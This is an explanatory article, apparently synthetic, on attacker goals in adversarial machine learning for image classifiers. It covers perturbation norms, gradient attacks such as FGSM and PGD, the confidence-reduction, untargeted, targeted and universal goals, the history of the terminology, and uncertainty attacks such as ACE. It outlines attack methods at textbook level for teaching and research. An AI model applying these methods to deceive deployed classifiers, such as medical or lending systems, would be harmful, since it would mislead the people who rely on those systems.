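# Attacker goals in adversarial examples: confidence reduction, untargeted, targeted and universal attacks

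## Classifiers, perturbations and what counts as a successful attack

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They almost imperceptibly changed photographs that a neural network had labelled correctly, and the network then labelled a whole column of them "ostrich", the label the researchers had chosen. Another attacker might aim for any wrong label, for lower confidence in the correct one, or for a single faint pattern that makes the network mislabel most photographs it is added to.

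The attacker's goal determines what the attacker has to compute, how large a change is needed, and which errors a defender needs to prevent. In malware detection, for example, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that classifying a malicious program as benign does harm, while the reverse error may interest nobody. Readers of published results also need to know the goal, because an attack that causes one chosen error 90 percent of the time is much stronger than one that causes any error at the same rate.

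### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, the format of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network passes the list through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and the last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so the softmax function converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. It does this by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Researchers treat the resulting numbers as probabilities, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one.

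Suppose a model knows three classes and a picture of a cat produces the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, their sum is 11.21 (before rounding), and the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The label is "cat". Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the label can also be read directly from the logits, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) does. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves them unchanged. An attacker who wants "dog" has to close a gap of 1.0, and one who wants "fox" a gap of 1.9. How hard that is in practice depends on how readily small changes to the pixels move each score.

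Let x be the input, p(x, k) the probability the model gives class k, and C(x) the class with the highest probability. The correct label y is the class the dataset records for x.

### Measuring the change

A perturbation δ is a list of the same length as x, which the attacker adds to x pixel by pixel. The values of the altered image, x + δ, must still lie between 0 and 1 for it to be a valid image. Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three common ones. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel.

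The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms can rank changes to the same image differently. Switching one pixel of an MNIST digit from fully off to fully on gives a value of 1 in all three norms. Changing every pixel by 0.1 instead gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 2.8 and an L-infinity of 0.1. A limit of 0.1 on L-infinity therefore allows only the second change, while a limit of ten pixels on L0 allows only the first. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the norms matches human perception very well.

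Perturbation limits must also be compared on the same pixel scale. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) sets an L-infinity limit of 10 for pixel values that run to about 250, which is roughly 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that 8-bit images discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that.

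There are two ways to pose the attacker's problem. One is to look for the smallest change that works; the other is to accept a limit on the change and do as much damage as possible inside it. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of attacks that use gradients, calls these minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks:

- Minimum-norm: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to x + δ meeting the attacker's goal.
- Fixed-budget: push the model's output as far as possible towards the goal, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

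The number ε is the perturbation budget. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest L2 change that would make the model predict a chosen label. Finding it exactly was too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the model's loss on the chosen label, and searched for a weighting at which the model predicted that label.

The two formulations are related because the smallest successful change for each image determines the result at every budget. An image withstands a budget of ε exactly when its smallest successful change is larger than ε. Scionis and colleagues use this to plot accuracy under attack as a curve over budgets, and they argue against testing at a single ε because the curves of different models can cross. When they moved the budget away from the value a standard leaderboard uses, 17 defenses for the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 shifted by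 at least five places in the L2 ranking. Their curves are still estimates, because an attack may miss the smallest successful change, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

### The input gradient, and who can compute it

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the correct label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to that label, which is 0.42 for the cat above. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and optimises over the input (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*).

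What makes this practical is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list that gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. Backpropagation, the algorithm that training already relies on, computes it cheaply. To cause any error, the attacker moves the pixels so that the loss on the correct label goes up. To cause a chosen error, the attacker moves them so that the loss on the chosen label goes down. With an L-infinity budget the simplest step, due to Goodfellow and colleagues, is

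δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x),

which shifts every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its entry. Projected gradient descent, the stronger method that Mądry and colleagues recommend, takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back inside the budget.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small shifts can matter using a linear score, which is a weighted sum of n pixels whose weights have average size m. Moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε·m·n. With 784 pixels, weights averaging 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the score moves by 0.78, most of the way across the gap between cat and dog. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with weights of the same size, the same shift would move the score by about 150. The L-infinity size of the change is 0.01 in both cases. Real networks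 are not linear, but many behave almost linearly near a given image.

Computing the gradient requires the weights. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and knows everything else about the system. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and often can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls access between these two "gray-box". NIST further divides black-box attacks by what the model returns. In score-based attacks, the attacker sees probabilities or logits and can use them to estimate the gradient by trial. In decision-based attacks, the attacker sees only the final label, and so cannot tell whether the model has become less confident.

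A black-box attacker can also build an adversarial example on a substitute model and try it on the real one. If it fools the real model too, the example transfers. Szegedy and colleagues observed this among small digit classifiers. Examples made for one model caused error rates of 2 to 87 percent in another, depending on the pair.

### The goals as conditions on the output

Norms and access describe what the attacker may do. The goal is a separate condition that the model's output must meet for the attack to succeed. The table compares the four conditions, using invented probabilities for the cat picture.

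| Goal | Condition | Cat / dog / fox after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence reduction | p(x + δ, y) < p(x, y) | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.11 |
| Untargeted | C(x + δ) ≠ y | 0.40 / 0.48 / 0.12 |
| Targeted, with target class t = fox | C(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y | 0.30 / 0.25 / 0.45 |
| Universal | C(x + v) ≠ C(x) for most x, with one fixed v | one picture cannot settle it |

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) described the attacker's goals for a single image in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added the universal goal a year later.

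Taken literally, the first condition is very weak. A fall from 0.66 to 0.65 meets it, so anyone measuring confidence reduction has to add a threshold. A targeted success is always an untargeted success too, so the smallest untargeted change can never be larger than the smallest targeted one. An untargeted success, however, does not always reduce confidence in the original label. If the probability of "cat" rises from 0.40 to 0.45, "dog" rises from 0.35 to 0.50 and the third class falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the label changes to "dog" even though the model's probability for "cat" has gone up.

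Unlike the conditions in the other three rows, the universal condition concerns a whole collection of images. In those rows the attacker sees x and then chooses δ, while a universal attacker chooses v first and cannot adapt it to each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues state the requirement as two constraints: the norm of v stays below a limit ξ, and the probability that v changes the label of a randomly drawn image reaches a level the attacker sets in advance. A universal attack can also have a target class t, with the condition that C(x + v) = t on most images.

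Authors attach different conditions to the term "adversarial example." *SDM* (2026), a paper on testing robustness, uses it only for untargeted examples, whereas NIST describes adversarial examples as inputs whose classification can be changed to any class the attacker picks. The term also does not guarantee that the attack succeeded. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview by the researcher who coined the term, counts an input as adversarial if the attacker meant it to cause a mistake, whether or not it does, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition.

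### Correct label or clean prediction

The untargeted row of the table compares the new label with y, the correct label, while the universal row compares it with C(x), the model's prediction on the unaltered image. The two tests agree if that prediction is correct. If the model already classifies a cat as a dog, an attack measured against the correct label succeeds without changing the image, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) notes that the smallest successful change is then zero. Measured against the clean prediction, the attacker still has to change the label from "dog", and changing it to "cat" counts as a success even though the model's answer is now correct.

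In an invented example, a model labels 80 of 100 images correctly. An attack changes the label on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20, and 4 of those 10 new labels are correct. The attack therefore changes 70 percent of the labels. Afterward, 76 of the 100 images are mislabeled, of which 60 are new errors and 16 were wrong before the attack. If one counts only the images the model had right at the start, the attack succeeds on 75 percent. These differences are modest, but they grow as the model's accuracy on unmodified images falls.

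Authors have used all of these. Szegedy and colleagues began with correctly classified images. Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that many papers require the original image to be correctly classified and that some ask only for a changed label. Definitions of the fooling ratio also differ. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined it as the share of images whose label changes, while a later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), defines it as the share of adversarial images the model gets wrong.

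The choice of label also matters when building the attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that a model trained on one-step gradient attacks scored better on attacked images than on clean ones. The attack used the correct label to compute each perturbation, and the model had apparently learned to detect traces of that label in the perturbation. The paper calls this label leaking and recommends computing the attack from the model's own most likely label instead.

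In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) describe a third possible standard, which compares the model's answer with the true label of the altered input rather than that of the original. All three standards agree if the model was right at first and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Otherwise they can give very different results. Suppose a classifier has perfectly learned a rule that answers "yes" when ten particular bits are all 1. Flipping about five bits, on average, changes its answer, which counts as a successful attack by the clean-prediction standard. But every answer it gives is correct, so no attack can succeed by the third standard. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the third standard for that reason. However, it requires a true label for every altered input, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019)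 notes that those labels usually do not exist. Experiments on images therefore use the original label and keep the changes small enough that it should still be correct.

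## How attacker goals for neural networks were named, 2006 to 2018

The names for attackers' goals come from computer security researchers, who were classifying attacks on spam filters and intrusion detectors by the mid-2000s, and from neural network researchers, who drew up their own list in 2015. Both groups used the word "targeted", but in the security work it meant an attack on a particular input, such as one email, while in most work on neural networks it now means an attack meant to produce a particular wrong label.

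### Choosing the victim

The security taxonomy appeared in a preliminary version in 2006. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, extended it and placed attacks on three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack tampers with the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits mistakes the trained model already makes, as adversarial examples do.
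- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets something harmful past the filter, which is a false negative. An availability attack gets legitimate material blocked, usually through false positives.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack aims at one particular instance, and an indiscriminate attack at a broad class of instances.

Two options on each axis give eight kinds of attack, although Barreno and colleagues add that specificity in particular is a spectrum. In one of their examples, a "shifty spammer" disguises messages to get them past a filter. The attack is targeted if the spammer has to get one chosen message through, and indiscriminate if any spam will do. The spammer wants the label "not spam" in both cases, but the indiscriminate spammer has more chances, since they need only one of many variants of an advertisement to get through.

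In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues kept the three axes and added privacy to the list of violations. They also described two attacks on SpamBayes, a filter that scores messages by the words in them. Both poison the training data so that the filter blocks legitimate mail. In the dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages containing a huge vocabulary. After training on them, the filter associates those words with spam and starts blocking legitimate mail in general. In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block one particular email, so they guess some of its words and put those in the attack messages. Huang and colleagues called only the focused attack targeted, even though the wrong label is "spam" in both attacks.

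### From two labels to a thousand

A filter with two labels can be wrong about a message in only one way, so the choice between an integrity and an availability violation also determines the wrong label. An integrity violation changes "malicious" to "benign" (an availability violation does the reverse). The security taxonomy therefore included the attacker's desired output under security violation, not under specificity.

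Barreno and colleagues considered only two classes. SpamBayes has a third label, "unsure", but they argued that most systems in practice make a single basic distinction, here between mail the user will see and mail the user will never see. They left larger numbers of classes to future work because extending the analysis of errors to them was "not straightforward".

A classifier with k classes can mislabel inputs from each class in k − 1 ways, so it can make k(k − 1) kinds of error: 2 for a spam filter, 90 for the ten MNIST digits and 999,000 for a photograph classifier with a thousand classes. The terms "false positive" and "false negative" are not enough to distinguish these errors, and an attacker may care a great deal which one occurs. Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) give the example of face recognition in their survey of attacks and defenses, *Adversarial Examples*. An attacker who wants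 to pass as an authorised user must be identified as that user, while one who wants to avoid detection can be identified as anybody else. Yuan, He and colleagues also note that targeted and non-targeted attacks are equivalent when there are only two classes.

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Security Matters*, attribute the change in the meaning of "targeted" to the number of classes. Intrusion detection and similar tasks mostly have two classes, so the desired output did not need to be named. Naming it became useful once image classifiers had thousands of classes. Li and colleagues call the question of whether an attack targets an input or an output the "central confusion" between the two settings.

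### Two early papers without a taxonomy

The papers that drew deep-learning researchers to the subject did not classify attacker goals. Szegedy and colleagues pursued several in one paper. Their introduction describes perturbations that maximise the network's prediction error, which suggests that any wrong label will do. Their formal problem, however, fixes a target label in advance, and they used this version to make the altered images that the network labelled as ostriches. For the MNIST digits, they counted any error and measured how much distortion it took to bring a network's accuracy down to 0 percent. They also altered pictures of cars so that a detector that only decided whether a picture showed a car failed to recognise them. Because the detector had only two possible answers, causing any error was the same as causing a chosen one.

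A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues mainly wanted a fast method. Their gradient step does not specify which label replaces the correct one, so they reported plain error rates, such as 99.9 percent for a simple MNIST classifier with an L-infinity budget of 0.25. In the paper's best-known picture, a network relabels a panda as a gibbon, but gibbon was not a chosen target.

The two papers share two authors, Christian Szegedy and Ian Goodfellow, but use "target" in nearly opposite ways. The target label in the 2013 formula is the wrong answer that the attacker wants, while the "targets" in the 2014 formula are the correct answers, the word's usual meaning in model training.

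### The four goals of 2015

Papernot and colleagues produced the first list of goals made for neural networks in November 2015. They considered only attacks on a network that has already been trained, and they took over the security term "integrity" for the correctness of its output. Papernot and colleagues define the four goals as follows:

- **Confidence reduction:** "reduce the output confidence classification (thereby introducing class ambiguity)".
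- **Misclassification:** "alter the output classification to any class different from the original class".
- **Targeted misclassification:** "produce inputs that force the output classification to be a specific target class".
- **Source/target misclassification:** make the network assign "a specific input" to a target class chosen in advance.

The phrase "original class" leaves open whether the attack has to beat the correct label or the clean prediction.

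In the accompanying figure, the horizontal axis orders the goals from easiest to hardest, and the vertical axis shows five levels of attacker knowledge. The best-informed attacker has the network and its training data. Next come attackers with only the network's architecture and weights, then those with only similar training data. An attacker with "oracle" access can submit inputs and see the outputs, which Papernot and colleagues compare to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography, where a codebreaker can have messages of their choice encrypted. The weakest attacker has a collection of past inputs and outputs but cannot try new ones, like a codebreaker in a known-plaintext attack. Attacks also get harder as the attacker knows less. A star marks the setting of the paper's own attack, which uses the architecture and weights to make the network classify a given digit as another chosen digit.

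The list replaces the security taxonomy's false positives and false negatives with a scale of how much the attacker demands of the output. Only the last goal on the scale, which refers to "a specific input", addresses the older question of which inputs the attacker cares about. The two hardest goals therefore differ only in whether the input is specified.

### Any input, or this one

Papernot and colleagues illustrate the difference with digits. In targeted misclassification, the attacker creates a set of speckles that the network classifies as a digit, and can start from a blank image. In source/target misclassification, the attacker adds a few speckles to an existing picture of a digit so that the network classifies it as another digit. Papernot and colleagues class the work of Szegedy and colleagues as source/target. Their example of targeted misclassification is "fooling images", noise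 patterns that a network confidently labels as, say, a television.

The targeted attacker needs some input x′ with C(x′) = t. The source/target attacker is given x and needs a small δ with C(x + δ) = t. An ordinary photograph of a television meets the first condition when t is "television", so the definition must also require that x′ does not really show a t. For a field of noise, no dataset label can confirm this, so a person has to look at the picture.

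The four goals are also only partly nested. Any input that achieves the source/target goal also achieves the targeted goal, because the network labels it t. But a speckle pattern that the network labels a 4 achieves the targeted goal without meeting the definition of misclassification, the goal one step lower on the axis, because the pattern had no original class. The order of the goals is therefore partly a claim about how hard they are in practice, which only experiments can settle.

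Even the 2015 paper does not keep the names "targeted" and "source/target" strictly apart. Its introduction uses "input targeted misclassifications" for changing given inputs to produce a specific label, which is the source/target goal. Carlini and Wagner called that goal "targeted" in their 2016 work on stronger attacks, and this became the usual name. A 2019 guide by Carlini, Papernot and colleagues lists "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for the same goal.

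The merger probably mattered little to most researchers, because their experiments start from real test images rather than a blank canvas. But it caused trouble for authors who kept all four goals, because they now had to give "targeted misclassification" a separate meaning. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues, 2018) explains the list with road signs. Its source/target attacker gets a stop sign classified as a "go" sign, while its targeted attacker gets "any input image" classified as "go".

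The word "any" has changed meaning here. In Papernot and colleagues' version, the targeted attacker needed only one input and could choose it freely. The road-sign example most naturally means that every input becomes "go". On that reading, the targeted goal is at least as hard as the source/target goal, because an attacker who can turn every image into "go" can also do it to the stop sign. Yet Chakraborty and colleagues kept the original order in their version of the figure, with source/target as the most complex goal.

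"Source" has drifted too, and later authors use it in at least three ways:

- **An input.** Chakraborty and colleagues follow the 2015 definition, in which the source is a specific input such as one image of a stop sign.
- **A class that the attack must be confined to.** Ogonna, Adeniran and Adeyemo (2024), in *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks*, give the example that only the "dog" class comes out as "cat".
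- **Half of a pair of classes.** Carlini and colleagues write of a source-target class pair, such as malicious programs that a detector labels benign. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *TabAttackBench*, similarly say that the attacker specifies both the input class and the output class.

These readings require different tests. If the source is an input, a researcher can attack each test image using one or more wrong labels as targets and report a single average success rate. If the source is a class paired with a target class, the researcher would naturally report a separate success rate for each pair, of which MNIST has 90. If the attack may turn only dogs into cats, the researcher also has to check that the model still classifies horses as horses.

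### Separating the victim from the label

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) proposed a way to resolve the confusion over "targeted". They belong to the older security tradition, and much of their review argues against dating the field from 2014, when deep-learning researchers took it up. They point out that researchers had tricked spam filters with carefully chosen words as early as 2004, and that later work on neural networks rediscovered well-known phenomena. The double meaning of "targeted" fits that history, since newcomers gave a second definition to a word already in use.

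Biggio and Roli kept the axis for security violations and divided specificity into two kinds. *Attack specificity* keeps the old meaning: an attack is targeted if the attacker wants errors on a specific set of inputs, and indiscriminate if the attacker wants errors on any input. *Error specificity* describes the output. An error is specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and generic if the attacker accepts any wrong class. In a footnote, they decline to follow earlier authors who used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors, because readers could confuse the two meanings.

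The two axes are independent, as an invented example of a face-recognition camera at an office door shows.

| | Error-specific | Error-generic |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | The camera takes one particular visitor for the director | The camera takes one particular employee for anybody else |
| Indiscriminate | The camera takes somebody, no matter who, for the director | The camera mistakes somebody, no matter who, for anybody else |

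Barreno and colleagues would call both attacks in the top row targeted, while most current authors would use the word for both attacks in the left column. Under either usage, the attack by the visitor who passes for the director is targeted and the one in the bottom right cell is not. The usages differ on the other two attacks.

The scheme classifies errors, so it has no category for an attacker who only wants to lower the model's confidence. The term "indiscriminate" doesn't cover universal perturbations either, because it describes which inputs the attacker cares about, not whether one fixed change has to work on all of them. Li and colleagues classify universal perturbations as an extreme case of untargeted attacks, but "untargeted" also doesn't specify whether the same change has to work on every input.

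Other surveys did not generally adopt the split. In the same year, Yuan and colleagues used an axis called "adversarial specificity", which covers only whether the attacker wants one particular wrong label or any wrong label. Earlier in the same survey, they use "specificity" differently when summarising the work of Barreno and colleagues, to mean the choice between a particular instance and a wide class.

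### Four goals, three or two

Later authors shortened the list in different ways. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, a survey that shares its main title with the one by Yuan and colleagues, name three goals: confidence reduction, "random misclassification" and targeted misclassification. "Random" here means any class except the correct one, not one picked by chance. They include confidence reduction, though they remark that the literature on adversarial examples does not explore it. They move the case of the blank canvas to their section on the attacker's capabilities, where they say that an attacker can either modify a normal input or generate one from noise. That seems a better place for it, since starting from noise does not determine which label the attacker wants.

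Li and colleagues use the now common terms "targeted" and "untargeted", but they also mention a goal missing from the 2015 list. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had proposed pushing the correct label out of the model's k highest-ranked answers. This is ordinary misclassification when k = 1, but when k = 5 the correct label has to drop to sixth place or lower, which matters for a system that shows its users several suggestions.

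The full list of four goals appears mostly in introductions. Ogonna and colleagues divide attacks into targeted and non-targeted in one section and present the four goals in the next, without saying how the two schemes relate. They cite a 2019 review for the four goals rather than the original paper, so the definitions may have drifted partly because researchers took them from secondary sources. A benchmark by He and colleagues, which tests attacks on tabular data such as loan applications, also begins with all four goals. They define confidence reduction as lowering certainty without changing the predicted label, a restriction that the 2015 wording does not contain. Their experiments cover five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, but only for non-targeted misclassification. They chose this goal because it takes less computation and any wrong answer can do damage in a real system.

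The older meaning of "targeted" has survived best in work on poisoned training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short overview, Jha (2025) recognises two goals for altered inputs and uses "targeted" to mean that the attacker chooses which wrong label the model gives. In the section on poisoning, Jha switches without comment to using "targeted" for attacks meant to cause errors on specific inputs, while "untargeted" poisoning lowers accuracy in general. Huang and colleagues drew the same distinction between the focused attack and the dictionary attack.

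Recent authors also differ over which goal to assume when none is named. For example, the 2025 NIST taxonomy and *SDM* give conflicting definitions of "adversarial example". A success rate for "adversarial examples" could therefore refer to either goal, unless researchers state the condition they tested.

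## Confidence reduction and untargeted misclassification

Confidence reduction and untargeted misclassification both push an input x away from its correct label y without choosing a replacement. They often share an objective, since an untargeted attacker who raises the loss −log p(x + δ, y) also reduces the model's confidence in y. But untargeted misclassification succeeds only when another class becomes more probable than y, whereas any drop in the probability of y counts toward confidence reduction.

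A larger drop in confidence in the correct label doesn't always make misclassification more likely. If a ten-class model gives the correct label a probability of 0.19 and every other label 0.09, the cross-entropy loss is 1.66 and the prediction is still right. If the model gives the correct label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, the loss is 0.71, but the prediction is wrong.

### An objective without a pass mark

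In its simplest form, confidence reduction is the problem

minimise p(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) call confidence reduction an attacker's easiest goal, because it can succeed even if the classifier still predicts the right class. He and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the label must stay the same. This limits how far the attack can lower confidence, because the top class of a model with K classes always has a probability of at least 1/K, which is 0.1 for ten classes and 0.001 for a thousand.

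"Confidence" can also mean the probability of the correct label, the probability of the predicted label, or the entropy of the whole output. The first two are equal when the model classifies the input correctly, but they can move in opposite directions when an attack changes the prediction. If the correct label, "cat", drops from 0.66 to 0.02 and "dog" rises to 0.97, the probability of the correct label has fallen, while that of the predicted label has risen from 0.66 to 0.97. Entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over the K classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes are equally likely.

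Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, point out that an attack on confidence can partially succeed, whereas an ordinary attack fails if it doesn't cross the decision boundary. Any threshold for success has to come from the system that uses the model. If a clinic's software accepts only predictions with confidence above 0.5, lowering the confidence in "cat" from 0.66 to 0.47 succeeds completely, but the same attack achieves nothing if the cut-off is 0.4.

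### Systems that act on confidence

Confidence reduction matters most where software or staff act on the confidence score. In selective classification, the model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains or hands the case to a person. An attacker who lowers confidence can overload the people who handle the rejected cases, and one who raises it can get a wrong answer accepted without review. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes these as attacks on availability and integrity, the same two violations that Barreno and colleagues used for spam filters. Its example of an availability attack is a hospital that orders unnecessary tests because someone has made the model unsure about patients' data. According to an earlier paper from the same group, *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty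 Quantification* (2023), raising uncertainty for all inputs can also lead people to disregard the system's outputs.

Other systems train a separate router to decide who handles each case. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) attack the router instead of the classifier's confidence, and they also distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks. Their untargeted attack sends a query to anyone but the best-suited expert. Their targeted attack sends it to a chosen expert, such as a specialist who is paid per query and shares the money with the attacker.

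The attacker may also be the model's owner. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes an institution that trains its model to be unsure about certain kinds of input, while keeping the predicted labels correct, so that it can deny service to the people those inputs represent. This attack changes the training rather than perturbing inputs, but it shows that low confidence can do harm even when every predicted label is correct.

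### The first attacks on confidence alone

In 2018, Serban, Poll and Visser remarked that the literature had not explored confidence reduction. The only use they mentioned for it was in active learning, where people label the examples on which a model is least confident. Researchers may have neglected it partly because it has no set threshold for success, and without one they cannot report a success rate.

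Ledda and colleagues credit Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack aimed at the uncertainty measure itself. The method, called ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), makes correct predictions less confident and wrong predictions more confident, without changing any label. For each image it works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the model's confidence in its predicted label, and keep only the signs.
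2. If the prediction is correct, move every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move every pixel in the direction that raises it.
3. If the label has changed, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times. If no attempt keeps the label, leave the image alone.

Accuracy therefore stays the same by construction, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. The attack instead worsens the ranking of predictions by confidence. To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv sort the predictions from most to least confident, accept a given share from the top, and compute the error rate among those accepted. Averaging that error rate over all possible shares gives the area under the risk-coverage curve.

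Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a photograph collection with a thousand classes. In the black-box tests, they queried the victim model only for its labels and took the gradients from ten substitute networks. For a ResNet50, a common image classifier, the average error rate among accepted predictions rose from 0.070 to 0.437 at a budget of 0.005 (on a 0-to-1 pixel scale), while accuracy stayed at 76.01 percent. Accepting predictions at random would have given about 0.24, the model's overall error rate, so users would have done better to ignore the attacked confidence scores. In a white-box attack on another network, EfficientNet, with the same budget, nearly all of the most confident 20 percent of predictions were wrong.

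ACE also worked against SelectiveNet, a network trained specifically to abstain when it is likely to be wrong. One version accepted about 78 percent of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67 percent of those it accepted. Under attack, the error rate rose to 8.29 percent at the same acceptance rate.

Galil and El-Yaniv report damage at a budget of 0.0005, but a change that small disappears when someone saves the image in 8-bit format. The smallest-budget results therefore apply only to an attacker who can feed unrounded numbers to the model. ACE also needs the correct label of every image to determine whether to raise or lower the model's confidence. Galil and El-Yaniv concede this, but they suggest that another accurate model could supply the labels, or that the attacker might not care whether the predictions are correct. For instance, someone trying to bankrupt a lender could raise confidence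 in every "approve" and lower it in every "reject".

### Does adversarial training protect confidence?

Ledda and colleagues do without correct labels. They define two attacks that apply to any input:

- Over-confidence: minimise −log p(x + δ, C(x)), which pushes the clean prediction C(x) towards a probability of 1.
- Under-confidence: minimise −(1/K) Σ log p(x + δ, k), summed over all K classes, which is smallest when every class has a probability of 1/K.

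Ledda and colleagues define an input's uncertainty span as the difference between the entropies that the two attacks reach. The span needs no threshold, because it measures how far an attacker can move the model's uncertainty in either direction. They also use it to bring together earlier attacks, including a 2024 framework of calibration attacks by Obadinma, Zhu and Guo. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80 percent of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 80 percent. One attack in that framework raises confidence on errors and lowers it on correct answers, as ACE does. Another sets a random confidence goal for each input, which does less damage but produces a more natural-looking spread of scores.

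Ledda and colleagues mainly asked whether adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked images so that it still labels them correctly, also protects the model's confidence. They argue that it should. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who cannot reach the boundary cannot maximise uncertainty. Adversarial training also leaves models underconfident, so an attack meant to make them overconfident has to raise their confidence by more.

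They tested 23 such models from the RobustBench leaderboard, using 150 steps of projected gradient descent on 8,000 images per dataset. Excluding one model whose gradients they considered unreliable, the average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10, where the maximum entropy is 2.30, and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where the maximum is 6.91. After the over-confidence attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and four of the eight ImageNet models had higher confidence than their accuracy justified.

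Galil and El-Yaniv had reached the opposite conclusion from a smaller test, in which standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against ACE. The two results may be compatible, because they measure different things. A narrow span limits how far each score can move, but ACE only has to change the order of the scores, and small movements are enough if correct and incorrect predictions start with similar scores. The two-class argument also weakens as classes are added. In a thousand-class model, the top label's score can fall from 0.98 to 0.10 while the image stays far from a change of label, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over the other classes.

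Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images of things the models had never been trained on, and attacked only these outliers, to make the models' predictions on them look certain. Before the attack, one model gave the outlier a higher entropy than the normal image in 84 percent of random pairs. After the attack, the figure was 35 percent, so the outliers usually looked like the safer predictions. For the other five models in that test, the figure fell from 82–84 percent to 64–68 percent.

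*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that perturbations aimed at entropy hurt an adversarially trained model that had looked robust to standard attacks. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports that overconfidence is easier to induce than underconfidence. An ordinary attack produces overconfidence as a side effect, because lowering the probability of the correct label reduces accuracy and can leave a wrong label with high confidence. Making a model underconfident while keeping it accurate is harder, because lowering its top score also tends to cause errors.

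Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, compared six established kinds of adversarial training under identical conditions. They used AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that change labels, so their benchmark measures whether a model shows uncertainty when it is fooled, rather than confidence reduction. Higher accuracy under attack did not reliably come with better detection of errors. On CIFAR-10, one newer method raised accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, from 68.05 to 69.90 percent compared with plain adversarial training, but its score for undetected errors got slightly worse, from 7.85 to 8.00. For three strong methods examined more closely, keeping the error rate on attacked images to 5 percent required rejecting at least 74 percent of them.

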